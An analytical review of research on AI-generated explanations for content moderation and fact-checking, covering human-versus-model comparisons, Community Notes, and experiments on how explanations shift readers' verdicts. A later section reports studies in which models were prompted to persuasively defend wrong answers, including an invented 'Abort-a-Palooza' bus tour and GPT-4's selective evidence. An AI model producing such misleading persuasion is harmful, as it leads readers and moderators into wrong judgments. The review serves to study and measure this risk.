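The models were also much weaker. Di Bonaventura and colleagues used the base versions of FLAN-T5, FLAN-Alpaca and mT0, and the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, all open models that were modest even then. When asked which kind of error was most frequent, four of the 15 participants named faulty logic, such as contradictory statements, and three named vagueness. Two each named cultural bias, invented facts and irrelevant information. Few of these problems would be as obvious in a sentence from ChatGPT. The weakness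 of the models is probably the largest part of the explanation, though no study has tested this directly.

The human explanations also did poorly in the study by Di Bonaventura and colleagues, where participants did not rate 38.55% of them as good. The researchers had built these reference explanations from the datasets with a template. For HateXplain posts, it read "it contains the following hateful words", followed by the annotators' highlights. For Implicit Hate Corpus posts, similar wording introduced the annotator's implied statement. For neutral posts, the whole explanation was "The text does not contain abusive content." Participants scored the models' explanations only when they had accepted the reference, so the models' explanations were never compared with the references that participants rejected.

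The studies also used different kinds of raters. Di Bonaventura and colleagues contrast their experts with the crowdworkers in an earlier 2,400-participant survey of GPT-3's explanations. Researchers who know how language models fail may well look harder for contradictions than someone doing small paid tasks. But calling them experts is generous, since on average they rated their own expertise in abusive language at 2.47 out of 5, between "advanced beginner" and "competent". They also agreed with one another only modestly (alpha = 0.38). None of these studies showed the same explanations to both groups, so we can't separate the effect of expertise from the effect of the models.

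Di Bonaventura and colleagues asked 15 AI researchers what a good explanation would look like. Even in this group, 11 wanted one that fits human reasoning (plausibility), and three wanted one that fits the model's (faithfulness).

### Newer models rarely face a human writer

Researchers in 2025 and 2026 have mostly compared models with each other. In *SMARTER* (2025), 14 Mechanical Turk workers chose between two models' explanations of HateXplain posts. The researchers had given both models the correct label. The workers had no significant preference on hateful or offensive posts, but overwhelmingly preferred Llama's explanations of why a post was normal.

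In *Explain the Flag* (2026), 18 annotators rated explanations of hate speech from two versions of a system, one using Claude and the other Llama models. The explanations scored around 4 out of 5 or higher for both content and fluency in English and French. Scores were lower in Greek. Some annotators commented that the explanations exaggerated how toxic a text was.

Yadav, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Hidden Mechanisms of Cross-Country Content Moderation with Natural Language Processing*, asked three models to explain why tweets had been blocked in Germany, France, India, Turkey or Russia. Five expert evaluators, two for each country, rated the explanations for 15 tweets per country without seeing the models' names.

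| | Aya-23 | Llama-3.1 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 3.74 | 3.57 | 3.74 |
| Helpfulness | 3.55 | 3.64 | 3.61 |

Aya-23 came first when evaluators ranked the models by preference but had the lowest helpfulness score, while Llama-3.1 came last and had the highest. The gaps are tiny, so this may be chance, but it is a reason to treat preference and helpfulness as separate questions. The models were also explaining decisions that somebody else had made, and may have had little information about the local rules. Yadav, Liu and colleagues describe the explanations as "about 72% helpful", which appears to be 3.6 divided by 5. If their scale starts at 1, as such scales usually do, 3.6 is only 65% of the way from the bottom to the top.

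These scores are hard to interpret without a score for human explanations. A score of 3.6 would be impressive if a moderator's own explanation scored 3.2, but poor if it scored 4.5.

*RAGing Against Misogyny* (Crescenzi, Muti and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how unreliable readers' preferences can be. It tests whether a Llama model explains implicit misogyny better when it can consult outside sources. In one example, an Italian comment about Elena Cecchettin, who spoke publicly after her sister's murder, praises "dignified silence" and complains about spectacle. Without sources, the model said the comment implied that women are exploited to attract audiences. With a Wikipedia page about the murder, it said the comment implied that women who speak publicly about their suffering are not dignified, which is much closer to the insult.

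Two of the researchers, both experts in misogynistic language, compared the explanations without knowing which version had produced each one. They preferred the ones written with sources, in both English and Italian. But they often disagreed at first, with a kappa (another chance-corrected measure of agreement) of 0.33 for English and 0.29 for Italian. After they discussed the disputed cases and judged them again, kappa rose to 0.70 and 0.93. Since two specialists with shared guidelines disagreed this often at first, a result from six raters could easily change with six different raters.

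### Community Notes

The largest recent comparison comes from X, formerly Twitter. Under its Community Notes system, volunteers write short notes with sources to correct or add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. A note becomes public only if raters who usually disagree with each other both find it helpful. X now also lets outside developers run AI programs that write notes, which are labeled as AI-written. Notes explain why a post was judged misleading, rather than why a post was removed, and their readers may not want to hear that explanation.

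In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. It searched the web and X, checked whether there was enough evidence, and wrote 1,614 notes. They compared these notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people.

Li and Bakker sorted raters into three groups by political leaning. Raters in the centre scored the AI notes about 10 percentage points higher than the human ones, which averaged around 78.5%. The advantage was about the same on the left, but only about one point on the right. The advantage was larger on posts about health and conspiracy theories, where authoritative sources are easier to find, and small or absent on posts about AI-generated content. Judging by the tags they attached, raters found the AI notes less opinionated and better sourced.

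Even so, only 13% of the AI notes became public, compared with 18% of the human notes. Li and Bakker attribute this to timing. X shows a post to AI writers only after enough users have flagged it, so on posts with both kinds of note, two-thirds of the human notes came first. Earlier notes collect more ratings, and the scoring system keeps scores low for notes with few ratings. To correct for this, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes still scored slightly higher (0.21 compared with 0.18), but the difference in how many would have become public was no longer significant.

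This is much better evidence than a survey of six people, because the raters were users judging notes on a live site. But it compares a program that its makers spent a month refining with whatever notes volunteers happened to write, and a careful professional might have done better than either.

Often, though, there is no human note to compare with the AI one. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) reports that most AI notes rated "helpful" are on posts for which no person had proposed a note. Moderation is probably similar, in that a platform that doesn't use a model's explanation is more likely to send a stock phrase than a carefully written paragraph.

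### Explaining why an act is wrong

*Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) compares the writing itself more closely, using moral judgments instead of posts. The psychologists gave 68 philosophy students ten short scenarios, such as a robbery at gunpoint or someone wearing a T-shirt to a funeral, and asked them to explain in a few sentences why the act was or wasn't wrong. For each scenario, they selected the best student answer and took GPT-4's first answer to the same question.

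This design avoids the main flaw in the comparisons with annotators because the students and GPT-4 did the same task. GPT-4's first attempts were far longer than the students', so Aharoni and colleagues set a limit of 600 characters. Its final answers averaged 405 characters, compared with 324 for the students'. On the robbery, the student wrote that the man had hurt an innocent person and robbed someone hard-working to feed an addiction, while GPT-4 wrote about the victim's "right to safety and personal autonomy".

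In the study, 286 American adults read pairs of answers, one by GPT-4 and one by a student, without knowing that a computer had written half of them. Only seven guessed. For each pair, participants answered questions such as which author seemed more intelligent or more trustworthy, or said they had no preference. According to the published version of the paper, the typical participant chose GPT-4 as more intelligent in three more of the ten pairs than the student, and chose GPT-4's answer as the one they agreed with in two more. GPT-4 also led on rationality, fairness and trustworthiness, but not on compassion.

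Readers preferred GPT-4's explanations fairly consistently but not overwhelmingly, even when compared with the best from 68 students. Its lead was larger for harmful acts like the robbery than for breaches of convention like the T-shirt. Platform rules cover both kinds of offence, so the lead might vary with the rule.

Once participants learned that a computer had written one answer in each pair, 80% identified the computer's answer more than half the time. About 70% mentioned word choice as a difference, and the same share mentioned length. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), attributes GPT-4's high ratings to its style. That fits the results for rewritten scientific prose, but when people agree with an answer more often, they may also be responding to its reasons.

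Readers also rated a model's advice above that of a more distinguished human writer. Danica Dillion and colleagues compared GPT-4o's advice on 50 ethical dilemmas with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes The New York Times' column "The Ethicist". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 participants rated GPT-4o's advice as more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate, with no significant difference on nuance. In a separate study, Dillion and colleagues found that people also preferred a GPT model's moral explanations to those of ordinary participants, though the differences were small. In Scientific American, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus urges caution about such findings because the columnist's questions are so difficult. It is also hard to say what "correct" means when participants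 rate answers to a dilemma.

In most of these moral studies, readers didn't know who wrote the text they were judging, but a platform may have to tell them. *A moral Turing test* compared justifications by people and by GPT-3.5, and found that readers agreed more with those they believed a person had written, regardless of who actually wrote them. Labelling an explanation as model-written might therefore reduce its advantage. On X, however, Li and Bakker's notes all carried such a label and still got better ratings than the human-written ones.

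## How far can a model's explanation move a reader's verdict?

Readers can find an explanation convincing and still judge the post as they would have without it. Huang and colleagues measured readers' verdicts, but the two kinds of explanation they compared argued for different verdicts. A fairer test is to have one writer argue for both verdicts on the same posts, then compare the verdicts readers reach.

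Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*, ran that test with GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT. This is the 2,400-person survey that Di Bonaventura and colleagues contrasted with their own 15 experts. GPT-3 is obsolete, so the size of the effects is only of historical interest. The design is still worth examining closely, partly because the study's best-known result is weaker than it sounds.

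### The same tweets, argued both ways

Wang and colleagues took 100 tweets from HateXplain that three annotators had each labelled hateful or normal. The majority label was hateful for 50 tweets and normal for the other 50. In each group, the annotators were unanimous on 25 tweets and split 2–1 on the other 25.

This selection leaves out tweets on which annotators disagreed only about whether the post was "hateful" or "offensive". *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) found that such cases make up 42.6% of the disagreements in HateXplain's test posts. Each split tweet in this experiment had been labeled hate speech by at least one annotator and normal by another.

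For every tweet, whatever its label, the researchers asked GPT-3 to explain why it was hateful and, separately, why it was non-hateful. They repeated both prompts with the phrase "Let's think step-by-step", which draws out longer reasoning. A fifth prompt asked only for the tweet's context and didn't mention hate. The first four prompts told GPT-3 which verdict to argue for, and none of the five asked it to decide whether a tweet was hateful.

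Each prompt also included four sample answers that GPT-3 had written and the researchers had picked for qualities such as soundness. In one, GPT-3 wrote that a tweet about a "jihadi terrorist country" is hateful because it mocks "Pakistan's status as a haven for terrorists", which repeats the insult as if it were a fact.

The survey had three rounds, each with different people:

1. Respondents saw a tweet alone and rated how hateful it was, from 1 to 5.
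2. Respondents saw a tweet with one explanation, for or against, and rated the tweet's hatefulness. They also rated the explanation's fluency, informativeness, persuasiveness and soundness.
3. Respondents saw either both sides next to each other or the context text, and answered the same questions.

Including the tweet shown without an explanation, there were eight versions of each tweet, and three people rated each version. That makes 2,400 ratings (8 × 100 × 3), the same as the number of respondents, so each person must have judged only one tweet. They therefore had no chance to learn how far to trust the explanations, whereas a moderator reviewing hundreds of posts would.

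A verdict shift here is the difference between two groups' average verdicts, so the researchers never observed any individual reader changing their mind.

The respondents lived in the United States and had to solve a sum such as 8 + 3. HateXplain's annotators had passed a harder test, a trial in which Mathew and colleagues kept 253 of 621 workers.

### "Maybe ban the nazis"

In one of the tweets, which was labeled non-hateful, a user suggested that someone should "maybe ban the nazis" before worrying about the user tweeting something for the thousandth time.

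GPT-3's short argument for "hateful" was that the tweet downplays Nazi ideology, which killed millions. Its short argument for "non-hateful" was that the tweet doesn't make "any negative or derogatory statements about Nazis", which is an odd defence of the tweet. The context it wrote linked the tweet to a recent controversy over Twitter banning users. This was a guess, because GPT-3 had only the tweet and the sample answers.

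| What the three readers saw | Their hatefulness ratings | Average persuasiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet alone | 2, 2, 4 | |
| Short "hateful" explanation | 4, 1, 4 | 2.0 |
| Short "non-hateful" explanation | 2, 1, 1 | 4.0 |
| Step-by-step "hateful" explanation | 3, 4, 1 | 3.0 |
| Step-by-step "non-hateful" explanation | 1, 1, 1 | 3.7 |
| Context only | 3, 4, 3 | 3.7 |

Readers of GPT-3's short "hateful" explanation had a low opinion of it, yet two of the three rated the tweet as hateful. Without an explanation, two of three had rated it as not hateful. This is weak evidence that the explanation changed the verdict, because the two panels were different people and the difference comes down to one extra person choosing 4.

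### Half a point on a five-point scale

Averages over 50 tweets are more informative than ratings from a single panel of three. The table shows the average hatefulness rating for each version, the shift from the rating of the tweet alone (in brackets), and the explanation's rated persuasiveness.

| Explanation shown | Non-hateful tweets | Persuasiveness | Hateful tweets | Persuasiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
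| None | 3.16 | | 3.96 | |
| Short, "hateful" | 3.64 (+0.48) | 3.37 | 3.94 (−0.02) | 3.60 |
| Short, "non-hateful" | 2.73 (−0.43) | 3.03 | 3.57 (−0.39) | 2.33 |
| Step-by-step, "hateful" | 3.25 (+0.09) | 3.27 | 4.39 (+0.43) | 3.38 |
| Step-by-step, "non-hateful" | 2.69 (−0.47) | 3.21 | 3.81 (−0.15) | 2.79 |
| Short, both sides | 3.14 (−0.02) | 3.20 | 3.97 (+0.01) | 3.19 |
| Step-by-step, both sides | 3.13 (−0.03) | 3.21 | 4.11 (+0.15) | 3.02 |
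| Context only | 2.82 (−0.34) | 2.71 | 4.05 (+0.09) | 1.86 |

The shifts in the context row are differences between the averages. Wang and colleagues report −0.24 and +0.11 instead. Their other twelve shifts match the differences between averages, so the −0.24 is probably a mistake for −0.34.

A short argument that a non-hateful tweet was hateful raised its rating by 0.48 points, which is 60% of the gap between non-hateful and hateful tweets among readers who saw no explanation. Those readers rated the non-hateful tweets at 3.16, slightly above the middle of the scale, and the hateful ones only 0.80 higher. Many of the tweets labelled non-hateful contained slurs, which probably raised their baseline ratings.

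The gap between readers' ratings of hateful and non-hateful tweets nearly disappeared when both came with a short argument for the wrong label. Readers gave the non-hateful tweets 3.64 and the hateful ones 3.57.

Step-by-step explanations shifted readers' ratings by 0.43 and 0.47 when they supported the dataset's label, but by only 0.09 and 0.15 when they opposed it, and neither of the smaller shifts was statistically significant. The short explanations had shifted ratings by 0.48 and 0.39 when they opposed the dataset's label.

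Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 had to make up convoluted reasons to defend a wrong label at length, and that readers noticed. Spelling out the steps may simply give readers more to check. The evidence comes from 100 tweets and one old model, and the researchers didn't set out to test this difference.

### Persuasiveness ratings and verdict shifts

The explanations that readers rated most persuasive did not move their verdicts furthest. The short "hateful" explanations of hateful tweets had the highest persuasiveness score in the table, 3.60, but changed the hatefulness rating by −0.02. The short "non-hateful" explanations of the same tweets lowered that rating by 0.39, although their persuasiveness score, 2.33, was the lowest of any explanations that took a side.

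GPT-3 argued for one side in eight of the table's combinations. Across these eight, the correlation between rated persuasiveness and how far readers' verdicts moved in the intended direction is about −0.2. With so few points, this is not evidence of a relationship in either direction.

Part of the reason is that people readily call an argument convincing when it supports what they already think, so their verdict doesn't change. Wang and colleagues explain the shift of −0.02 this way, since readers already considered those tweets hateful. This can't be the full explanation, because the step-by-step version raised the same tweets' score from 3.96 to 4.39.

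Readers notice when an explanation supports a doubtful decision. In *Explain the Flag*, too, annotators rated the content of explanations lower when the classification was wrong, though they still found the writing acceptable. But in Wang and colleagues' experiment, explanations that readers rated poorly could still change their verdicts; a reader can reject most of an explanation and still wonder whether the tweet was a joke.

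Persuasiveness scores are therefore a poor safety check. A platform that asked reviewers how convincing the explanations were could easily miss the ones that were changing decisions.

### Both sides at once

When readers saw the case for and the case against together, their average ratings hardly changed. The largest change was +0.15, for hateful tweets with step-by-step explanations, and it wasn't significant. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend showing both sides to reduce the risk of misleading moderators. Later researchers have tested this idea with other kinds of advice.

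An unchanged average doesn't show that readers judged the tweets better. If an explanation helped readers agree with the dataset, the gap between hateful and non-hateful tweets should widen from 0.80. The gap was 0.83 with the short two-sided texts, which is practically the same, and 0.98 with the step-by-step ones.

Among the versions that didn't argue for a single verdict, the context texts widened the gap most, to 1.23. But readers rated them the least persuasive in the study, and Wang and colleagues call this kind of prompt the least effective because many of the texts only summarised the tweet. A plain summary may help despite these low ratings, perhaps because it makes people read the tweet again.

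The two-sided explanations were also long, averaging 75 words in the short version and 173 in the step-by-step version, compared with 28 for the context texts. Single-sided explanations were probably about half as long, at around 40 words for the short ones and 90 for the step-by-step ones.

Some of the longest texts didn't fit on one phone screen, and 69 of the 300 people who received them didn't scroll to the end. These explanations gave both sides, with the "hateful" argument first, so those readers could have missed the reply to it.

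After removing those 69 people, Wang and colleagues found fewer misclassified tweets. They take this as a sign that reading to the end helps, which is plausible. But the removal also left only 231 ratings for 100 tweets. Many tweets no longer had three raters, and two raters can tie. They don't explain how they counted ties.

### Did explanations mislead people on 20% of tweets?

The paper claims that GPT-3's explanations can cause people to misclassify roughly 20% of tweets, but this figure depends heavily on what counts as a misclassification.

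Wang and colleagues counted ratings of 1 or 2 as non-hateful and 4 or 5 as hateful, then took the majority label from each panel of three raters. They don't specify how they counted a 3. They compared each panel that had seen an explanation with the panel that had seen only the tweet, and counted the tweet as misclassified if the two majorities differed.

The standard for a correct answer was the opinion of three other people who saw no explanations, rather than HateXplain's label or an expert's. By this definition, that panel could not make a mistake. But two panels of three will often disagree even if nobody sees an explanation.

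To estimate how often, suppose that every tweet has a usual label, the one most people would give it, and that each rater has a 79% chance of giving that label. A panel's majority gives the usual label if all three raters do, or if exactly two do:

0.79³ + 3 × 0.79² × 0.21 ≈ 0.886

Two panels disagree if one gives the usual label and the other doesn't. This can happen in two ways, depending on which panel is the odd one out:

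2 × 0.886 × 0.114 ≈ 0.20

Two panels would therefore disagree on about 20% of tweets with no explanation at all.

The 79% is an assumption, but the choice of tweets supports it. HateXplain's three annotators were unanimous on half of the tweets and split 2–1 on the other half, where only one pair of annotators in three agreed. Overall, two-thirds of pairs agreed. Raters who each had a 79% chance of giving the usual label would agree in pairs at almost the same rate (0.79² + 0.21² ≈ 0.67).

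Other groups of annotators agree about as often:

- Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023), in *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, had 22 bilingual people label 96 texts as hateful or not. Pairs agreed 64.2% of the time, which by the same arithmetic means that panels of three would disagree on about 24% of texts.
- Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, had 16 Americans label 50 texts as offensive or not, all chosen because earlier annotators had disagreed about them. Pairs agreed 68.3% of the time, which implies about 18%.

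This estimate is probably too low because it treats all tweets as equally hard. Suppose raters all agreed on half the tweets and decided the other half by coin flip. Pairs of raters would agree 75% of the time, more often than in any of these groups, but two panels would still disagree on 25% of tweets.

Using the same people twice wouldn't remove the problem. In both studies by Abercrombie and co-workers, people who relabelled the same texts after at least two weeks repeated their earlier answer only about three-quarters of the time. Even the majority answer of all 22 bilingual annotators changed on 11.6% of the texts.

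An arithmetic question wouldn't screen out this kind of disagreement either, because much of it doesn't come from carelessness. Muhumuza and colleagues looked at pairs of HateXplain annotators who had disagreed over whether a post was hateful or offensive. In 58% of those pairs, the words the two annotators highlighted overlapped by more than half, and some pairs highlighted exactly the same words. These annotators had apparently seen the same thing in the post but disagreed about whether it was bad enough to count as hateful.

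Wang and colleagues' own results also suggest noise in the ratings. The short two-sided explanations barely changed average ratings, yet the researchers still counted a significant number of misclassifications with them. Many hateful tweets also became "non-hateful" when readers saw the context text, even though the average rating for hateful tweets rose slightly. Explanations could produce this pattern by raising some tweets' ratings and lowering others', but chance differences between panels would also produce it.

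A half-point shift must still move some panels across the threshold, so the true effect is not zero. Finding out how many of the 20% that shift accounts for would have required a second panel that saw only the tweets, and 300 more respondents.

### Why the average shifts hold up

This objection doesn't undermine the average ratings, because chance differences in how strict the panels are mostly cancel out in an average. In the count of misclassified tweets they add up, since each difference that changes a tweet's majority verdict raises the count by one, whichever way the verdict changes.

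Ratings also shifted toward the verdict in the explanation. In the second round, one group read an explanation that called a non-hateful tweet hateful, and another group read one that called it not hateful. With short explanations, their average ratings were 3.64 and 2.73, a difference of 0.91. Because both groups rated in the second round, an unusual first-round panel couldn't have caused this difference.

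Each average comes from 150 ratings (50 tweets, three people each). On a scale from 1 to 5, ratings with a given average are most scattered when everyone picks one end or the other. Even then, the standard error of the difference would be

√(((5 − 3.64)(3.64 − 1) + (5 − 2.73)(2.73 − 1)) ÷ 150) ≈ 0.22

and 0.91 is about four times that, far too much for chance. For hateful tweets with short explanations, the corresponding difference is smaller, at 0.37. With step-by-step explanations, it is 0.56 for non-hateful tweets and 0.58 for hateful ones. GPT-3's side of the argument clearly influenced the ratings, at least for these tweets.

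### The verdict or the reasons?

It is less clear which part of the explanations swayed readers. GPT-3's explanations usually stated the verdict outright, as in "This tweet is hateful because". Readers might have followed that verdict and ignored the reasons, especially if they took it as a hint about the expected answer. Wang and colleagues didn't test a version that gave only a verdict, so they couldn't separate the verdict's effect from that of the reasons.

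A model's suggestion can sway people's judgments even without an explanation. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 410 crowdworkers tagged excerpts from community conversations with themes such as vaccine hesitancy. In one set of conversations, from New York, when workers hadn't seen GPT-4's tags, a majority of five chose 40% of them. When the tags were shown without reasons, the figure was between 81% and 87%, whether or not the workers knew that the tags came from an AI.

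That jump is much too big to be chance variation between panels, but the task differed from judging whether a tweet is hateful. Workers had 20 possible tags to consider, and a suggestion could remind them of one they had overlooked. Someone judging a tweet has only one question to answer, so they don't need such a reminder.

Wang and colleagues' results also suggest that readers respond to more than the verdict. The short and step-by-step "hateful" explanations gave the same verdict on the same tweets, but on non-hateful tweets the short ones raised ratings by 0.48 and the step-by-step ones by 0.09. On hateful tweets, the step-by-step ones raised ratings more. If readers had only looked at the verdict, the two versions should have had about the same effect.

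The experiment included no human-written explanations, so it can't show whether people would have argued better than GPT-3. HateXplain couldn't have supplied them because it has only highlights. To find out, researchers would need to pay people to write arguments for both sides about the same tweets, each about as long as GPT-3's.

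## Do explanations still persuade when the decision is wrong?

Explanations often still persuade people when the decision is wrong. People follow a model's wrong answers less often than its right ones, but in several experiments an explanation made them follow the wrong ones more often than they did without it. Most of this evidence comes from outside moderation. Researchers can only measure overreliance, which means following a system's advice when it is wrong, if they know which advice was wrong. The GPT-3 hate speech survey could only compare its readers' judgments with those of three other readers. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that a model's output can also be partly correct or a matter of opinion. News headlines and exam questions have clearer right answers, but judging them is a different task from deciding whether a remark about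 pensioners demeans anyone.

### Wrong reasons and belief

*Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 1,192 people in the United States judged whether statements were true. Each person rated 20 statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw feedback from an AI, and could then change the rating, which gave 23,840 observations. About half judged news headlines and the others judged trivia. Some saw only a label, such as "This is FALSE", and others saw a label with a reason. Half of the feedback was deliberately wrong.

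Danry and colleagues had GPT-3 write the reasons by completing either "This is true because" or "This is false because". One false headline claimed that Planned Parenthood had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". Prompted with "This is true because", GPT-3 described a nationwide bus tour with a stop in Raleigh. The researchers call such wrong explanations deceptive, but they chose which answer GPT-3 had to justify.

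The table gives their estimates for headlines, in points on the five-point scale.

| | Belief in false headlines | Belief in true headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of a wrong label alone | +0.71 | −1.72 |
| Further effect of a wrong explanation | +0.32 | −0.72 |

The label did most of the work, and the explanation added a bit over 40% to its effect.

Wrong explanations also changed ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis. They suggest that wrong explanations may be more novel or emotional, but the difference could simply arise because ratings can move further in the wrong direction. Someone who rates a true headline 4 can go up by only one point after an honest explanation, but down by three after a wrong one. The result doesn't show that false reasons are more convincing than true ones. Comparing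 wrong labels with and without explanations gives better evidence, because both push readers in the same direction.

The published version, *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (2025), leaves out the trivia and reports 11,780 observations from 589 people. One sentence in its methods still lists 23,840 observations for those 589 people, which would be about 40 each instead of 20. The main estimates are the same in both versions, so they come from the smaller sample.

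Very little protected people from being misled. Those who did well on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers were no less affected. People who trusted AI more were more easily swayed by wrong labels, but trust made no difference to how much the explanations added to the labels' effect. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline believed it more after a wrong explanation. Danry and colleagues suggest overconfidence as the reason, but participants rated their knowledge after reading the explanation, so the explanation itself may have made them feel knowledgeable.

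Wrong explanations seemed to be less persuasive only when their logic was bad. Some of GPT-3's explanations were logically invalid, meaning that the verdict wouldn't follow even if every statement in them were true. For false headlines, belief was 0.35 points lower when the wrong explanation was invalid than when it was valid. Danry and colleagues infer that some readers noticed the flaw, and they recommend teaching people to spot such flaws. But readers who noticed a flaw in an argument against a true headline should have believed the headline more, and the estimate for true headlines was also negative (−0.31, not statistically significant). Perhaps a muddled explanation makes people doubt the headline whether it is true or false.

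This task differs from moderation because participants mostly could not tell whether there had been a bus tour, whereas a moderator can read the post and the rule. Moderators depend on the model in a similar way only when it supplies background, such as what a group stands for or what a coded phrase means.

*LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* (Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues, 2024) used wrong answers that were more arguable, as moderation decisions often are. The researchers took 500 multiple-choice questions about common sense and picked the second-best answer to each. For example, the options for what the government sometimes has too much of include "control" and "trouble". The researchers told GPT-4, Claude and GPT-3.5 to convince an audience that the second-best answer was "definitely correct". Crowdworkers rated how convincing that answer was as 1, 3 or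 5, both before and after reading the explanation.

| Explanation by | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.96 | 3.53 | +0.57 |
| Claude | 3.66 | 3.72 | +0.06 |
| GPT-3.5 | 3.74 | 3.84 | +0.10 |

All three increases are statistically significant, but they don't show that GPT-4 was the most persuasive of these now outdated models. The "before" scores differ by up to 0.78, which is more than the whole increase for GPT-4, even though nobody had read an explanation yet. The raters were therefore probably different people with different standards. Those who read GPT-4's explanations still found the answers less convincing afterwards than the other raters had at the start. Also, no group rated the answers twice without reading an explanation in between, and some people may change a rating just because they are asked again.

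Raters gave GPT-4's explanations 4.68 out of 5 for factual correctness, although all the explanations defended answers that the researchers counted as wrong. An explanation can defend a wrong answer with true facts by choosing which ones to mention. Ajwani and colleagues had another version of GPT-4 look for persuasion strategies in 100 of these explanations. It found selective evidence in 79 and emphasis on the chosen answer's advantages over the others in 90. The researchers expect models to use the same strategies when defending correct answers, so finding one in an explanation wouldn't show that the answer is wrong.

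### Wrong reasons and accuracy

A change in belief matters most if it leads to worse decisions. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) measured this with 80 crowdworkers, who each checked 20 claims written by others to be hard to verify. Some saw only the claim. Others also saw passages from Wikipedia, an explanation that GPT-3.5 had written from those passages, or both. A fifth group saw two GPT-3.5 explanations side by side, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false. The single explanations gave the right verdict for 78% of the claims.

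The table shows how often people judged claims correctly, separately for the claims that GPT-3.5 got right and those it got wrong.

| What people saw | GPT-3.5 right | GPT-3.5 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Both sides | 73% | 56% |

Each claim was either true or false, so 35% accuracy means that people followed the wrong explanation 65% of the time and did worse than random guessing, which would be right about 50% of the time.

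Overall, people who read the explanations were right 74% of the time, compared with 73% for those who read the passages. The explanations were also much faster, at one minute per claim instead of two and a half. Whether they are worth using depends on how often the model is right. If *p* is the share of claims it gets right, explanations and passages lead to equal accuracy when

0.87*p* + 0.35(1 − *p*) = 0.79*p* + 0.54(1 − *p*)

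which gives *p* ≈ 0.70. Above that, explanations win on average. A current model would probably be well above it on claims like these, though this calculation assumes that people would treat its right and wrong explanations as they treated GPT-3.5's. But a high average doesn't help someone who is reading one of the wrong explanations, or the author of a post that a moderator removes because of it.

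Wang and colleagues had recommended showing moderators arguments for both sides. In this experiment, doing so raised accuracy from 35% to 56% when the single explanation was wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% when it was right. By the same arithmetic, showing both sides is better only if the model is right less than 60% of the time. Some of the benefit also came because GPT-3.5 sometimes failed to argue for the wrong answer. In about a quarter of cases, people noticed that both texts supported the same answer, a clue they would lose with a model that argues either side well.

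When people rejected a wrong explanation, the most common reason (41%) was that it contradicted itself. One explanation called it false that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then said he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx. This fits earlier findings that people are more sensitive to whether a model's answers are consistent than to whether they are correct (summarised in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, 2025). Newer models contradict themselves less, so their errors may be harder to catch this way.

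Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested a newer model in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* and found that explanations made no measurable difference to participants' accuracy. They asked 320 people to use a short table of facts to predict either whether an adult earned more than a certain amount or whether a student passed a course. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, which was right roughly 70% of the time. Three of the four groups also saw an explanation, which was neutral for one group, written to persuade for another, and written to be extremely persuasive for the third.

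People followed the prediction more often with a neutral explanation than with none. The persuasive explanations didn't increase this further, and the extreme ones seem to have put some people off. In an unplanned analysis, Marusich and colleagues found that much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions, which would explain why accuracy didn't improve. For example, if a model is right 70% of the time, and people follow it 3 percentage points more often when it is right and 7 points more often when it is wrong, their accuracy stays the same (0.7 × 3 = 0.3 × 7).

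Of these tasks, this one is probably the least like moderation, because nobody can check from a student's alcohol consumption and number of absences whether the student passed. Participants did learn after every decision whether they had been right, which moderators rarely do, but explanations still didn't improve their accuracy.

### An exception on law school questions

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which explanations helped people catch a model's mistakes. Eighty people answered ten logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam. All saw GPT-5's answers, and the researchers had chosen the questions so that six answers were right and four wrong. Some also saw an explanation by GPT-5, one by a human expert, or GPT-5's probabilities for each option.

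| What people saw | Followed a right answer | Corrected a wrong answer | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and GPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

People who read GPT-5's explanations did better than GPT-5 itself, which was right on 60% of these questions. They also did better than people who read the experts' explanations, and they rated GPT-5's explanations as clearer.

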